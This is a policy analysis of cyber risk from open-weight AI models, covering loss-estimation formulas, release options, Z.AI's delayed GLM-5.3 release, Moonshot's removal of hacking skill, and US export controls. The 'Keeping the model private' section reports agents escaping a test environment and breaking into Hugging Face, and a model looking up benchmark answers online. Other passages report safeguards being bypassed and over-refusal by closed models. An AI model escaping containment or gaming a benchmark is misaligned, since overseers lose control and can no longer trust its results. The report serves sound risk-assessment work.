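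The timing alone does not show that GLM-5.3 caused the wave. Its weights had been public for only weeks, but the leading closed models were improving too, and defenders were using both open and closed models to search for flaws. Disclosures often come from people who look for flaws in order to repair them. To connect the wave with open models, investigators would need files from the attackers' machines, as in the Taiwan case, or at least a rise in exploitation that followed a particular release and had no other explanation.

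### Would an open Mythos have been a disaster?

People disagreed about this as soon as Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. The company wrote that such capabilities would soon spread and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" if the model reached criminals or hostile states. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, predicted "chaos".

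Lambert, whose newsletter Interconnects often defends open models, was sceptical but not dismissive. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he conceded that the case was more nuanced than earlier alarms about open models, which concerned more hypothetical risks. By June, Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, thought progress in open models had made the argument about restricting Mythos irrelevant.

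On 6 October Lambert went much further, writing that if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos in April, security incidents would have increased but the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected existing trends to accelerate, with no sudden change in the level of risk. He reasoned that GLM-5.3 had reached the same threshold and that little had visibly changed in the month since its weights came out. *GLM-5.3*, an article by the hosting company Donweb, supports his claim about the threshold, reporting that GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview.

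By the time GLM-5.3 was released, selected defenders had spent months using Mythos Preview to find flaws in software. Anthropic had restricted Mythos to allow this preparation. An open release of Mythos in April would have come before anyone had found those flaws. The month after GLM-5.3's release may have been quiet because the preparation worked, so it can't show that the preparation was unnecessary.

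A month is also a short time. Epoch AI published its Firefox results more than three weeks after Lambert's post, so researchers were still finding out what GLM-5.3 could do. Private use leaves so few traces that we should expect hardly any attacks to be publicly attributed to the model, whether or not criminals were using it. But everyone would see widespread failures of hospitals, banks or power supplies even if nobody could identify the model, so Lambert's evidence does count against predictions that disruption on that scale would follow within weeks.

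On 30 October, after the wave of disclosures, Lambert wrote that he largely stood by the argument but was nervous about it. He was no longer sure "fine" was the right word for what he now called a forced and expensive change in how the industry works with software. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had spoken of a period of instability. But he took Epoch AI's Firefox experiment as a reminder that finding an exploit is only one step in a longer process, and he noted that the chaos had so far affected only those who run large digital products.

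He also thinks that open models help to balance attack and defence, and at least one case supports this. Axios reported that when Hugging Face was investigating a breach, the leading American models refused to help, so the company used the open model GLM-5.2 instead. One case doesn't show whether open models help defenders more than attackers overall, and Ament and colleagues expressly make no claim about that.

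The warnings are hard to test as well. "Could be severe" gives no date or scale, so almost nothing that happens would contradict it. Wiblin's remark was about criminals or hostile states getting Mythos when few others had it, and nobody has tested that case. Sceptics also point out that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on several tests and that its launch caused no catastrophe. But OpenAI could monitor the people using GPT-5.5, so its launch is weak evidence about the risk from open weights. The evidence for the warnings, from the British ranges and Firefox, shows that an attacker with an open model could do serious damage, but not how many attackers are trying.

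Both sides could learn more from measurements that don't require identifying the model, such as the time between the publication of a fix and the first attacks on the flaw it repairs. Researchers could compare this interval before and after the release of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, and between open-source and closed-source programs. If open models are helping attackers in the way Epoch AI's experiment suggests, the interval should shrink first for open-source software, where anyone can read the repaired code.

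## Turning the evidence into an estimate of added risk

Tests measure what a model can do, and incident reports describe some of what attackers have done. Someone deciding whether to release a model also needs a rough estimate of how much extra harm would follow. To make that estimate, an assessor has to combine the model's test scores with estimates of how often people attack, how often they succeed and how much damage each success does.

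A simple formula does this:

added yearly loss = N × (p₁ − p₀) × L + q × D

N is the number of attempted attacks a year, and L is the average loss from a successful one. The success rate is p₀ without the release and p₁ with it. The last term covers disasters too rare to show up in an average, where q is the increase in the yearly chance of a disaster and D is its cost.

### A worked example with invented figures

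Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year against a group of companies, and each success costs the victim $50,000. If a new model raises the success rate from 1 to 2 percent, it adds 100 successful attacks and $5 million in losses a year. But if attackers can already download a model that gives them a 1.8 percent success rate, the same new model adds only 20 successful attacks, or $1 million in losses.

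Now suppose the release also adds 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster. On average, that adds another $1 million a year in losses, for a total of $2 million. Companies and their insurers could probably absorb the first $1 million, which comes from 20 losses of $50,000. The disaster almost certainly won't happen in any given year, but nobody could easily absorb it if it did.

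The assessor should therefore report the two amounts separately. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) also recommends modelling extreme losses separately, because experts find it hard to allow for them when estimating an average. It adds that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that losses will exceed a certain amount.

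The formula keeps the number of attempts fixed, which is often unrealistic. A model that makes attacks cheaper may lead people to attack more often. In the example with the 1.8 percent baseline, suppose attempts rise by a tenth, to 11,000. Successes then go from 180 to 220, and the added loss doubles to $2 million. An assessor who expects such a change should subtract the total loss without the release from the total loss with it.

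### Small additions that accumulate

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and tools. It is worth estimating, but it can mislead when developers release one model after another. Suppose five releases each raise the success rate by 0.2 percentage points, taking it from 1 to 2 percent. Each adds only $1 million a year in ordinary losses, but together they add $5 million. A rule that allows any release adding less than $2 million a year would allow all five, but would block a single release that raised the rate from 1 to 2 percent, even though criminals would end up with the same capability.

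The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the previous edition of the review by Bengio and colleagues, calls this the "boiling frog" problem. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* connects it to the choice of baseline. A developer that compares its model with 2023 technology will count the whole $5 million, while one that compares it with the most dangerous model already available will count only the last $1 million. The paper's review of company policies found that developers do not consistently say which comparison they use.

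There are good grounds for using the latest models as the baseline. Refusing the fifth release would not undo the other four, so it would prevent at most $1 million a year in ordinary losses. If another developer was going to publish an equivalent model five months later, refusal would prevent only about $417,000 in total, and defenders would go without the model for those five months. Tse and colleagues accept this reasoning and consider the added risk minimal when a model just replicates capabilities that are already cheap and easy to get.

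But all five developers can make the same argument, and each can be right about its own release. A developer deciding about one model needs the marginal figure, while a government writing rules needs the total because its rules can affect all five releases. An assessor can easily publish both. Tse and colleagues also want developers to review periodically whether accumulated progress has changed the level at which they should hold a model back.

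The defence also depends on the rival model being a true equivalent. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, examined a related practice, in which a company relaxes its safeguards because a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. They found that six companies' policies referred to competitors' models in a way that might permit this. OpenAI set some of the clearest conditions. It said it would relax safeguards only if doing so did not meaningfully increase overall risk, and that it would acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the competitor.

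Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can check such conditions reliably. A company may overestimate a rival's model because it relies on the rival's publicity, or underestimate safeguards that the rival keeps confidential. Two models with different strengths may also be more dangerous together than either alone. A single careless release could lead several companies to relax their safeguards at once.

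An assessor who assumes that attackers can use a closed model as freely as an equally skilled open one will set p₀ too high and underestimate the added risk.

### What company thresholds measure

An estimate is useful for a decision only if someone has settled how much risk is too much. Most large developers have set thresholds in advance, but for capability rather than expected loss. The Frontier Model Forum explains that risk thresholds are based on the right quantity but are hard to apply reliably because future risks are so uncertain. Capability is easier to test. Training compute is easier still to measure, but it is a poor guide to danger.

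*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the thresholds in company policies from 2024 and 2025. The table gives a selection.

| Company | What calls for more precautions | Figure given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Removing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-protected targets | None |
| Anthropic | Significantly improving or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks | None |
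| Google DeepMind | Enough help with major attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" | None |
| Microsoft | Meaningful help for less skilled attackers in carrying out highly disruptive attacks | None |
| Meta | Automatically finding and exploiting flaws in popular, well-protected software | Flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find |
| Magic | Making it cheaper for an expert to find unknown flaws or break critical infrastructure | Costs fall at least tenfold |

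Companies revise these policies often. Google DeepMind, for example, said in February 2025 that its precautions might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, then removed that line in September.

Jackson and colleagues object that words such as "meaningful" and "significant" leave too much to the company's judgement. An early OpenAI draft from 2023 proposed a more precise threshold, which would have treated a model as high-risk if it more than doubled the productivity of people doing key cyber tasks. OpenAI later dropped the figure, and Jackson and colleagues could not find out why.

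They also criticise thresholds that give only a yes or no. OpenAI found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss fell short of "High" capability, for instance, but that result doesn't measure how much harm its release might cause. A model just below a threshold could easily do more damage than one above it. If the weaker model added half a percentage point to the success rate of 100,000 attempted attacks, 500 more would succeed. A stronger model that added two percentage points to the success rate of 1,000 attempts would add only 20.

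Their other complaint is that companies concentrate on spectacular attacks and may miss gradual improvements in common ones. Their example of a spectacular attack was a fully automated one on a network with the best available protection, which they considered unlikely at the time. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since come closer to such an attack on the British ranges, though against an easier target than the one in Meta's policy. The complaint about common attacks still holds, because a small improvement in fraud could affect far more people.

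Of the policies in the table, Google DeepMind's comes closest to the formula because its threshold refers to expected harm, which the formula calculates. But the policy gives no figure, so two careful assessors could agree on the expected harm and still disagree about whether a model had crossed the threshold.

Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should cross a threshold at a lower capability level than a closed one, because more people can modify it and nobody can supervise them. They would also consider how well society could withstand the attacks. The same model could then be acceptable in a country with strong defences but not in one without them, although a developer can't confine public weights to the first country.

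### From test results to probabilities

Jackson and colleagues propose replacing yes-or-no thresholds with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities. Each point represents an uncertain factor, such as the quality of an attacker's messages or the effectiveness of a company's email filter. Arrows show which factors affect others. When new evidence changes one probability, a program recalculates the rest.

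Their example is phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive message to get a password or persuade someone to open a harmful file. They cite an experiment in which 54 percent of people clicked on a link in messages from an automated AI system, about as many as for messages by human experts. The rate for traditional phishing was 12 percent. Suppose, with an invented figure, that one in ten of the messages attackers send is of expert quality. The overall click rate is then

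0.10 × 54% + 0.90 × 12% = 16.2%

If AI raised the share of expert-quality messages to half, the click rate would rise to 33 percent. The same probabilities also give the chance that a clicked message was of expert quality, which is one in three in the original case. Investigators could reason in the same way from an attack to its likely causes.

A real network would need many more links, including filters, staff training and how quickly defenders adapt. Jackson and colleagues would fill it with test results, records of past attacks, intelligence about current attackers, studies of how people respond and expert opinion, and would have to keep updating it. They have not produced such an estimate for a real model, and they acknowledge that nobody has a standard way to convert test results into probabilities. Their proposal would usefully make an assessor's assumptions visible, but it can't supply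 the missing data.

Murray and colleagues quantified nine attack scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. For each one, they multiplied the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage. This is the formula above with N split into two factors.

Analysts can estimate an attack's chance of success by multiplying the chances of success at each step. If an attack has five necessary steps, and each has a 50 percent chance of success once the previous steps have succeeded, the whole attack works about 3 percent of the time. A model that raises one step to 90 percent raises the overall figure to only 5.6 percent. A large percentage-point gain on a test of one skill can therefore mean a much smaller percentage-point gain in completed attacks.

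The leading models of October 2025 increased expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios, compared with a world where attackers got little or no help from AI. Expected losses fell in the other two, partly because of how the team produced its estimates. The team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions. The comparison measures AI's total contribution. To estimate the effect of one release, an assessor would have to run the calculation once with the best model already available and again with the new one.

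### The weakest inputs

The number of attempts is especially hard to establish because attackers don't publish their failures, and victims often don't report attempts or never notice them. Losses are uncertain too, since companies have reason to hide them and ransom payments vary greatly from year to year.

The change in success rate is also uncertain, even though it draws on test scores, because it is a small difference between two uncertain numbers. In the example, attackers succeed 1.8 percent of the time with the available model and 2 percent with the new one. If the true rate for the available model is 1.6 percent, the added loss is $2 million instead of $1 million, and if it is 2 percent, the added loss is zero. Testing the available model carefully therefore matters as much as testing the new one.

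Where there are no data, assessors ask experts. Murray and colleagues invited 43 security specialists to estimate the effects of AI on ransomware attacks against small companies, and nine agreed. For each input, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their reasons and estimated again. This procedure is meant to bring out disagreements without forcing consensus.

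The experts differed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about the chance of success. One expert, apparently overlooking the no-AI baseline, gave a figure only a third as high. Some of the wider disagreement may arise because the number of attackers, unlike a probability, has no fixed upper limit.

For the other eight scenarios, the team used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate the experts. On the ransomware scenario, which had both human and model estimates, the model's probabilities were on average within 6 percent of the human ones, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower. The results for the other eight scenarios may therefore understate the risk if the human experts were right, but nobody knows whether they were.

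Real evidence can gradually replace these guesses. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a certain number of observations. Suppose an expert expects 2 percent of attacks to succeed, and the assessor gives this opinion the weight of 100 attempts. If investigators then record 4 successes in 400 real attempts, the combined estimate is 6 in 500, or 1.2 percent. The expert's opinion counts for less as investigators record more attempts, provided they include the failed ones.

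This doesn't work for rare disasters. If the yearly chance of a disaster were 1 in 10,000, the chance of 30 years without one would be 99.7 percent. If the yearly chance were 1 in 1,000, it would still be 97 percent. Thirty years without a disaster would barely help an assessor decide between the two rates, yet the disaster term in the example would be $1 million at the lower rate and $10 million at the higher one.

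### Stating the uncertainty and what would change the estimate

A single figure such as $2 million doesn't show any of this, so an estimate needs a range. If the number of attempts, the change in success rate and the loss per attack could each be three times higher or lower, the estimate of $1 million in ordinary losses becomes a range from about $37,000, using all the lowest values, to $27 million, using all the highest. But all three are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction.

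Murray and colleagues deal with this by having a computer draw a random value for each input and multiply the values together, repeating the process thousands of times. If each threefold range has a 90 percent chance of containing the truth, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the combined 90 percent range is about $150,000 to $6.7 million. The middle estimate is still $1 million, but the average is nearly $2 million because the high values are much further from the middle than the low ones. Multiplying three best guesses may therefore underestimate the expected loss. If the inputs tend to be too high or too low together, the range is wider.

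Tse and colleagues say that estimates for open-weight models should have wider uncertainty ranges than those for closed models, because it is hard to know whether any safeguards will survive further training. Assessors should account for this before the decision is made, while a wide range can still be a reason to wait for better tests.

Analysts should also state what evidence would change their estimate. A stronger open model from another developer would raise p₀, so this release would add less risk, even though the total risk would be higher. A successful attempt to fine-tune the model further would raise p₁. Better records of failed attacks could raise or lower the estimate. Tse and colleagues recommend testing again whenever the training data, later training, tools or form of release change materially.

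*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes grouping systems by expected harm and deciding in advance what precautions each group requires. This would stop a developer from choosing its limit after seeing the result. But estimating the harm doesn't determine where the limit should be. Jackson and colleagues point out that what risk is intolerable is a question for society, and that the people exposed to cyberattacks usually have little say in whether a company releases a model.

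For the hypothetical release, a useful statement would give ordinary losses of $150,000 to $6.7 million a year, name the open model used as the baseline and its test date, and also report the total increase since before AI. It would list the disaster separately, perhaps with a yearly chance of between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. If the disaster would cost $10 billion, its expected loss is between $100,000 and $10 million a year, so the decision may depend mainly on the disaster's probability, which is the number the assessor knows least about.

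## Choosing how to release a model

A developer that has estimated the added risk has options between withholding the model and publishing its weights. The table lists six forms of release, from the most restrictive to the least. Because nobody can recall published weights, a very uncertain estimate is a reason to start with one of the most restrictive forms.

| Form of release | Control that remains | Who loses access | When it suits |
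|---|---|---|---|
| No release | All of it, unless someone steals the weights | Everyone outside the company | The model adds a severe new capability and the developer hasn't finished testing it |
| Trusted access | Vetting, monitoring and account closure | Defenders who don't qualify | Defenders need time to repair flaws before others gain the same skill |
| Monitored public service | Filters, monitoring and account closure | People whose legitimate requests the filters block | Filters can separate most harmful requests from useful ones |
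| Hosted fine-tuning with checks | The same, plus the power to reject training data or delete a finished copy | Customers who can't share their training data | A few known customers need specialised models |
| Delayed open weights | Full control until the release date, very little afterwards | People who need a private copy have to wait | Someone will use the delay to repair flaws or complete tests |
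| Immediate open weights | Only what the developer built into the model | People without suitable hardware | Equally dangerous open models already exist |

Developers often use several forms of release at once. In June 2026 Anthropic offered an upgraded Mythos to its security partners and a restricted model, Fable 5, to everyone else, according to *Anthropic Offers Mythos Upgrade for Cyber Partners and a ‘Safe’ Version* (2026).

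### Keeping the model private

A private model can still do harm if someone steals its weights or if it causes damage during the developer's own tests. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that agents OpenAI was evaluating escaped from ExploitGym, the exploit-writing test, and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, mentions a milder case in which Kimi K3 got out of a test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online. A company that withholds a model because it is dangerous has to be able to contain it during testing.

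Withholding a model also keeps defenders from using it. If open models reach the same level four to seven months later, withholding will have prevented some attacks, but software will be no safer by then. Withholding therefore works best as a temporary measure, while the developer finishes its tests or sets up a programme for defenders. OpenAI's delay of Astra in August 2026 was one example.

### Who gets into Glasswing and Daybreak

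Trusted access is meant to let defenders use a model in the months before open models catch up. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic has given selected defenders, including large organisations, access to Mythos Preview since April 2026 and helped pay for their use of it. Fasano and colleagues say the aim was to give defenders a head start before attackers had similar models.

OpenAI privately launched a security model the same month and convened a similar working group. Its access programme, Daybreak, lets customers use the more permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber, while GPT-6 Cyber went first to a small approved group. Both companies require organisations to register before using the models most capable of writing exploits.

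Under these terms, the developer knows who its users are, can look for unusual activity and can close an account. But it can't see what a customer does with an exploit after receiving it, and a criminal who takes over an approved account gets a more permissive model than the public has.

Critics complain that trusted access leaves out small defenders. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe objected that defenders had been refused the most advanced model just as attackers gained one nearly as good that they could run in secret. Saxe also expected a black market in access to open models, like the existing ones for malware and stolen passwords. Baptista and Chen report that Z.AI made a related argument when it launched GLM-5.3, saying that open-source developers and smaller security teams should have advanced defensive tools too.

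However, small teams can download GLM-5.2 as easily as attackers can, so the restrictions on Mythos didn't leave them with worse tools than criminals. They did miss the head start, but they still get some of the benefit, because when a Glasswing participant finds a flaw in widely used software, everyone who installs the fix is safer. But nobody in the programme is likely to examine a small hospital's badly configured servers, or a program its staff wrote ten years ago.

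A developer can help some of these people without giving them the model. Axios reports that Z.AI lets open-source maintainers have a GLM model scan their code for flaws. The maintainers receive the findings, and the developer decides what the model looks for. But a long list of flaws may burden a project run by two volunteers more than it helps, unless someone also offers to fix them.

### What a public service can block

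For the general public, Anthropic relies on classifiers, programs that screen requests to the model. Anthropic intends Fable 5's classifiers to block help with sabotage, ransomware, evading security software and exfiltrating stolen data. It groups these requests together because they help attackers far more than defenders. This is a sensible way to handle dual use, since most defenders need to know whether a flaw is real and very few need working ransomware. Professional testers who imitate real intruders sometimes need the blocked material, and they would have to apply for trusted access.

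Strict refusals limit a model's use for hacking, but they also block some legitimate users. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI, a nonprofit, couldn't finish its hacking benchmark on Anthropic's Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently, while GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks. The German site KIberblick, in *GLM-5.3*, mentions an open-source maintainer whose commercial model refused to analyse a flaw in the maintainer's own software.

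A public service is suitable if users can tolerate such errors and the provider watches for abuse. Providers don't always do so, and none interrupted Epoch AI's Firefox experiment.

### Fine-tuning on the provider's machines

Some customers need a model that knows their own software or security procedures. With hosted fine-tuning, the customer uploads training data, and the provider trains a copy of the model on it without handing over the weights. The provider can reject suspicious data, but that isn't enough, because even harmless data can make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

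The provider therefore also has to test the finished copy for lost refusals and new hacking skill, and repeat the tests whenever the customer trains it further. If the copy fails, the provider can delete it. All this takes time and money, so hosted fine-tuning suits a few known customers better than thousands of anonymous ones. A provider that lacks the resources to test each copy would do better not to offer the service, as OpenAI decided for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Organisations that can't let their data leave their own machines, such as a defence contractor with secret code, can't use this option.

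### Z.AI's two-week delay

When Z.AI introduced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it held back the weights for two weeks. The company said the model was so capable at finding and exploiting flaws that it wanted to test and strengthen its controls first. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said he knew of no Chinese lab that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before (eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*).

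During the delay, subscribers could use Z.AI's model for programming from $18 a month, but only vetted security partners could use its sensitive exploit features. Z.AI argued that defenders needed the model too, writing that "an open world cannot have only open attack surfaces". To support this, it published a list of 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects.

It is much harder to establish what changed before the weights appeared on 28 August. According to a Chinese news report, *GLM-5.3*, Z.AI said it had added two weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation. Baptista and Chen list the protections the company described: systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Z.AI can run the screening and monitoring on its own service, but someone who downloads the model can leave them out. Only the refusal training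 is part of the weights, and Z.AI hasn't said whether it did any of that training during the delay.

The model card for *GLM-5.3* gives programming and hacking scores but no results from the safety evaluation and no list of changes. KIberblick concluded that outsiders can't judge what the delay achieved. The delay evidently didn't produce strong safeguards, since Fasano and colleagues got past the model's safeguards with simple techniques a month later.

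The delay could have been useful in other ways, but two weeks is very short. In the earlier invented example, where a release added $1 million a year in ordinary losses, postponing it by two weeks would avoid only about $38,000. The value of a delay depends mainly on what people do during it. Security partners can find serious flaws in two weeks, but software developers then have to repair them, and users have to install the repairs. The model's developer could tie the release to that work instead of choosing a date in advance, for example by waiting until the most serious flaws its partners found have been repaired.

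Z.AI's licence also requires any company with more than $10 billion in revenue over twelve months to pass Z.AI's security review before it offers GLM-5.3 to customers as a hosted service. Everyone else may run, modify, fine-tune and sell the model without a review. The requirement covers the largest cloud companies but not the small hosting companies that an attacker might prefer. It doesn't apply to GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version that Z.AI released a day earlier under a standard open licence.

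Z.AI acknowledged that it could not control how people used or changed the model after publishing the weights. Hugging Face has since recorded about 410,000 downloads of the larger model in a month, and lists 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones. The original weights take up about 1,500 gigabytes, but KIberblick calculated that a 467-gigabyte compressed version would just fit on an Apple desktop computer costing a little over €10,000. That price would deter a casual user but not an established criminal group.

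Publishing immediately would have given up even those two weeks. An immediate release is easiest to justify when a worst-case fine-tuning test shows that the model can't be made more dangerous than existing open models. It is hard to justify for a model like GLM-5.3, which CAISI ranked as the best open model for hacking. Three days after Z.AI introduced it, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with security skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.AI, and the warning applies as much to a release after two weeks as to an immediate one.

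### Moonshot's attempt to remove hacking skill

Moonshot tried to reduce the risk of Kimi K3.1 Pro by changing the model itself. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the further training that turned Kimi K3 into the new model included practice in hundreds of kinds of work. As this training continued, the model kept getting better at finding and exploiting flaws. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the practice exercises. Moonshot removed both from the version it planned to publish and kept the general programming work.

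The company then measured the effect on its own unpublished test. The tasks involve recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with security protections switched on. A model succeeds if it gains the ability to run any code on the target within three attempts.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as published | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
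| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5% |

Removing the material lowered the model's score by 9.5 points. Without the removal, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have scored 57.2 points higher than Kimi K3, so about five-sixths of the improvement remained. The effect looks somewhat larger when measured by failures, because the share of tasks the model failed doubled from 9.5 to 19 percent. The published model can still exploit most of the flaws in the test.

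Moonshot infers that general coding skill carries over to security work, which is plausible. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out how a program handles unexpected input, and correct its own mistakes, and ordinary programming practice teaches much of that. If the inference is right, developers can't remove hacking skill just by leaving hacking out of the training, and models will tend to get better at hacking as they get better at programming.

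But the comparison doesn't show that programming practice is enough by itself. Kimi K3.1 Pro started from a model that could already solve a third of the tasks, so it had some security knowledge before Moonshot removed anything. The additional programming practice may have helped it use that knowledge better. To find out, Moonshot would have to pay to train a new base model with security material removed from the original training too.

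AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot's stated aim is to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot says Kimi K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. But someone who can't get access to those closed models can use only what they can download. Under Moonshot's rule, an open release could give that person a major new capability if a closed model already had it.

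On Moonshot's test, the removal lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score from above that of DeepSeek's open model to below it. This doesn't show that the release added no risk, because the test is unpublished and nobody outside Moonshot can check the results.

Moonshot did not say whether fine-tuning restores what it removed. The omission is serious because the people who most want a hacking model are also the most likely to fine-tune one. If a little fine-tuning brought the score back to 90 percent, the removal would protect the public only from people who use the model as published. If Moonshot has kept the stronger version, it also has to guard that version against theft.

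The company still deserves credit for publishing a comparison that few developers provide. Maier suggests asking others to report the same figures. A measure of how much the removal harmed defensive work would also be useful. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations inspect their own software, including neglected older systems, but its test measured only exploitation.

### Safeguards built into the weights

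UK AISI has outlined open problems in managing the risks of open-weight models, along with methods for training, safeguarding, auditing and access. It says no current approach guarantees safety, but several could meaningfully reduce the risk, especially in combination. Training a model to refuse and removing dangerous material from the training data are the main protections that stay with a downloaded model. Current protections against later fine-tuning are unreliable.

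Many open models refuse too little even before anyone alters them. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations in the British and American tests. Better refusals would still be worth having, because they could discourage a curious teenager and might delay a novice who doesn't know where to find an altered version. But they shouldn't reduce the estimated risk from skilled teams.

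The protection from removing training material could in principle last longer, because an attacker would have to teach the model the missing skill instead of just ending its refusals. Casper and colleagues left open whether this could work for hacking. Moonshot's figures suggest that removing material late in training has only a small effect. They don't rule out a larger effect from removing it at the start, but doing so could also make the model worse at repairing flaws.

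Auditing can show whether the other measures work, though it doesn't make a model safer by itself. Before publishing the weights, the developer could give them to outside testers, with enough time and computing power to try to restore the missing skill under secure conditions. The developer could then report how much effort this took and how capable the altered model became, without publishing the method. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot was due to publish its weights, so testing before release is possible. However, a few days or weeks may be too short for this kind of work.

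### Evidence to ask for before approving a release

The reviewer may be a company's safety committee, an outside auditor or a government official. Whichever form of release the developer proposes, the reviewer should see the risk estimate, the baseline model and the date of the tests.

| Proposed form | Evidence the reviewer should ask for |
|---|---|
| No release | Who can reach the weights, how the company contains the model during tests, and when it will reconsider the decision |
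| Trusted access | How the company vets applicants, whom it has turned away and why, how it detects stolen accounts, and how many of the flaws found have been repaired |
| Monitored public service | Results of outside attempts to get past the filters, the share of legitimate security requests they block, and how quickly the provider has stopped simulated attackers |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Tests of skill and refusals before and after fine-tuning, including copies trained on harmless data, and proof that the provider can delete a copy |
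| Delayed open weights | Everything required for immediate release, plus what the delay is for, who will do the work, and which results would postpone publication |
| Immediate open weights | A worst-case fine-tuning test against equally well-trained open rivals, an outside test of whether removed skills return, the total risk from successive releases, and proof that defenders need the weights themselves |

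If the developer can't provide the evidence needed for one form of release, the reviewer can approve a more restrictive form and set a date to reconsider. For open weights, the reviewer should require the missing results before publication.

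## Finding the gaps in national controls

A reviewer can demand this evidence only if a law or the company has given the reviewer authority over the release. Laws rarely do so, as a test case shows. Suppose five people download GLM-5.3, fine-tune it to write exploits, and post the new weights on a public hosting site. They have no revenue and spend a few thousand dollars on rented computers.

A government could intervene when Z.AI publishes the original model in China, when the team trains its own version, when the team posts that version, or when somebody uses it in an attack. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) warned that current governance frameworks are not equipped for models that nobody can recall. In the test case, almost none of the rules written for AI apply to the team, and the laws that might apply are mostly older ones about hacking tools.

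### Washington's order, framework and accord

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He told agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Taking part is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence to publish or distribute a model.

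Ten days later the Commerce Department used a much stronger power against Anthropic, which had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. As Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, the department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export either model to any foreign person, including those inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Egan (2026), a former legal adviser to the State Department, described the controls as "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

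Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of what led to the controls. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic then found that weaker models could do the same, including Kimi K2.7, whose weights are public. It still added a filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also refuses more harmless requests. The government approved Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. If Anthropic's account is right, customers lost access to two closed models for more than two weeks because of a capability that was also available in a model anyone could download.

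On 4 August, White House officials showed the leading companies the testing framework that Trump had ordered, but they did not publish it. People familiar with the framework, cited by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), said that it covered only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, so American open-weight models were exempt. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported this in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. The exemption may not last, since officials told the companies that they were considering extending the framework to open models, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*.

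CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the framework's text was still unpublished. A month later, Conner (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* and wrote that it was still unclear which models it covered. Xinhua also reported that industry representatives thought it risky to release a model without the review, even though it is voluntary.

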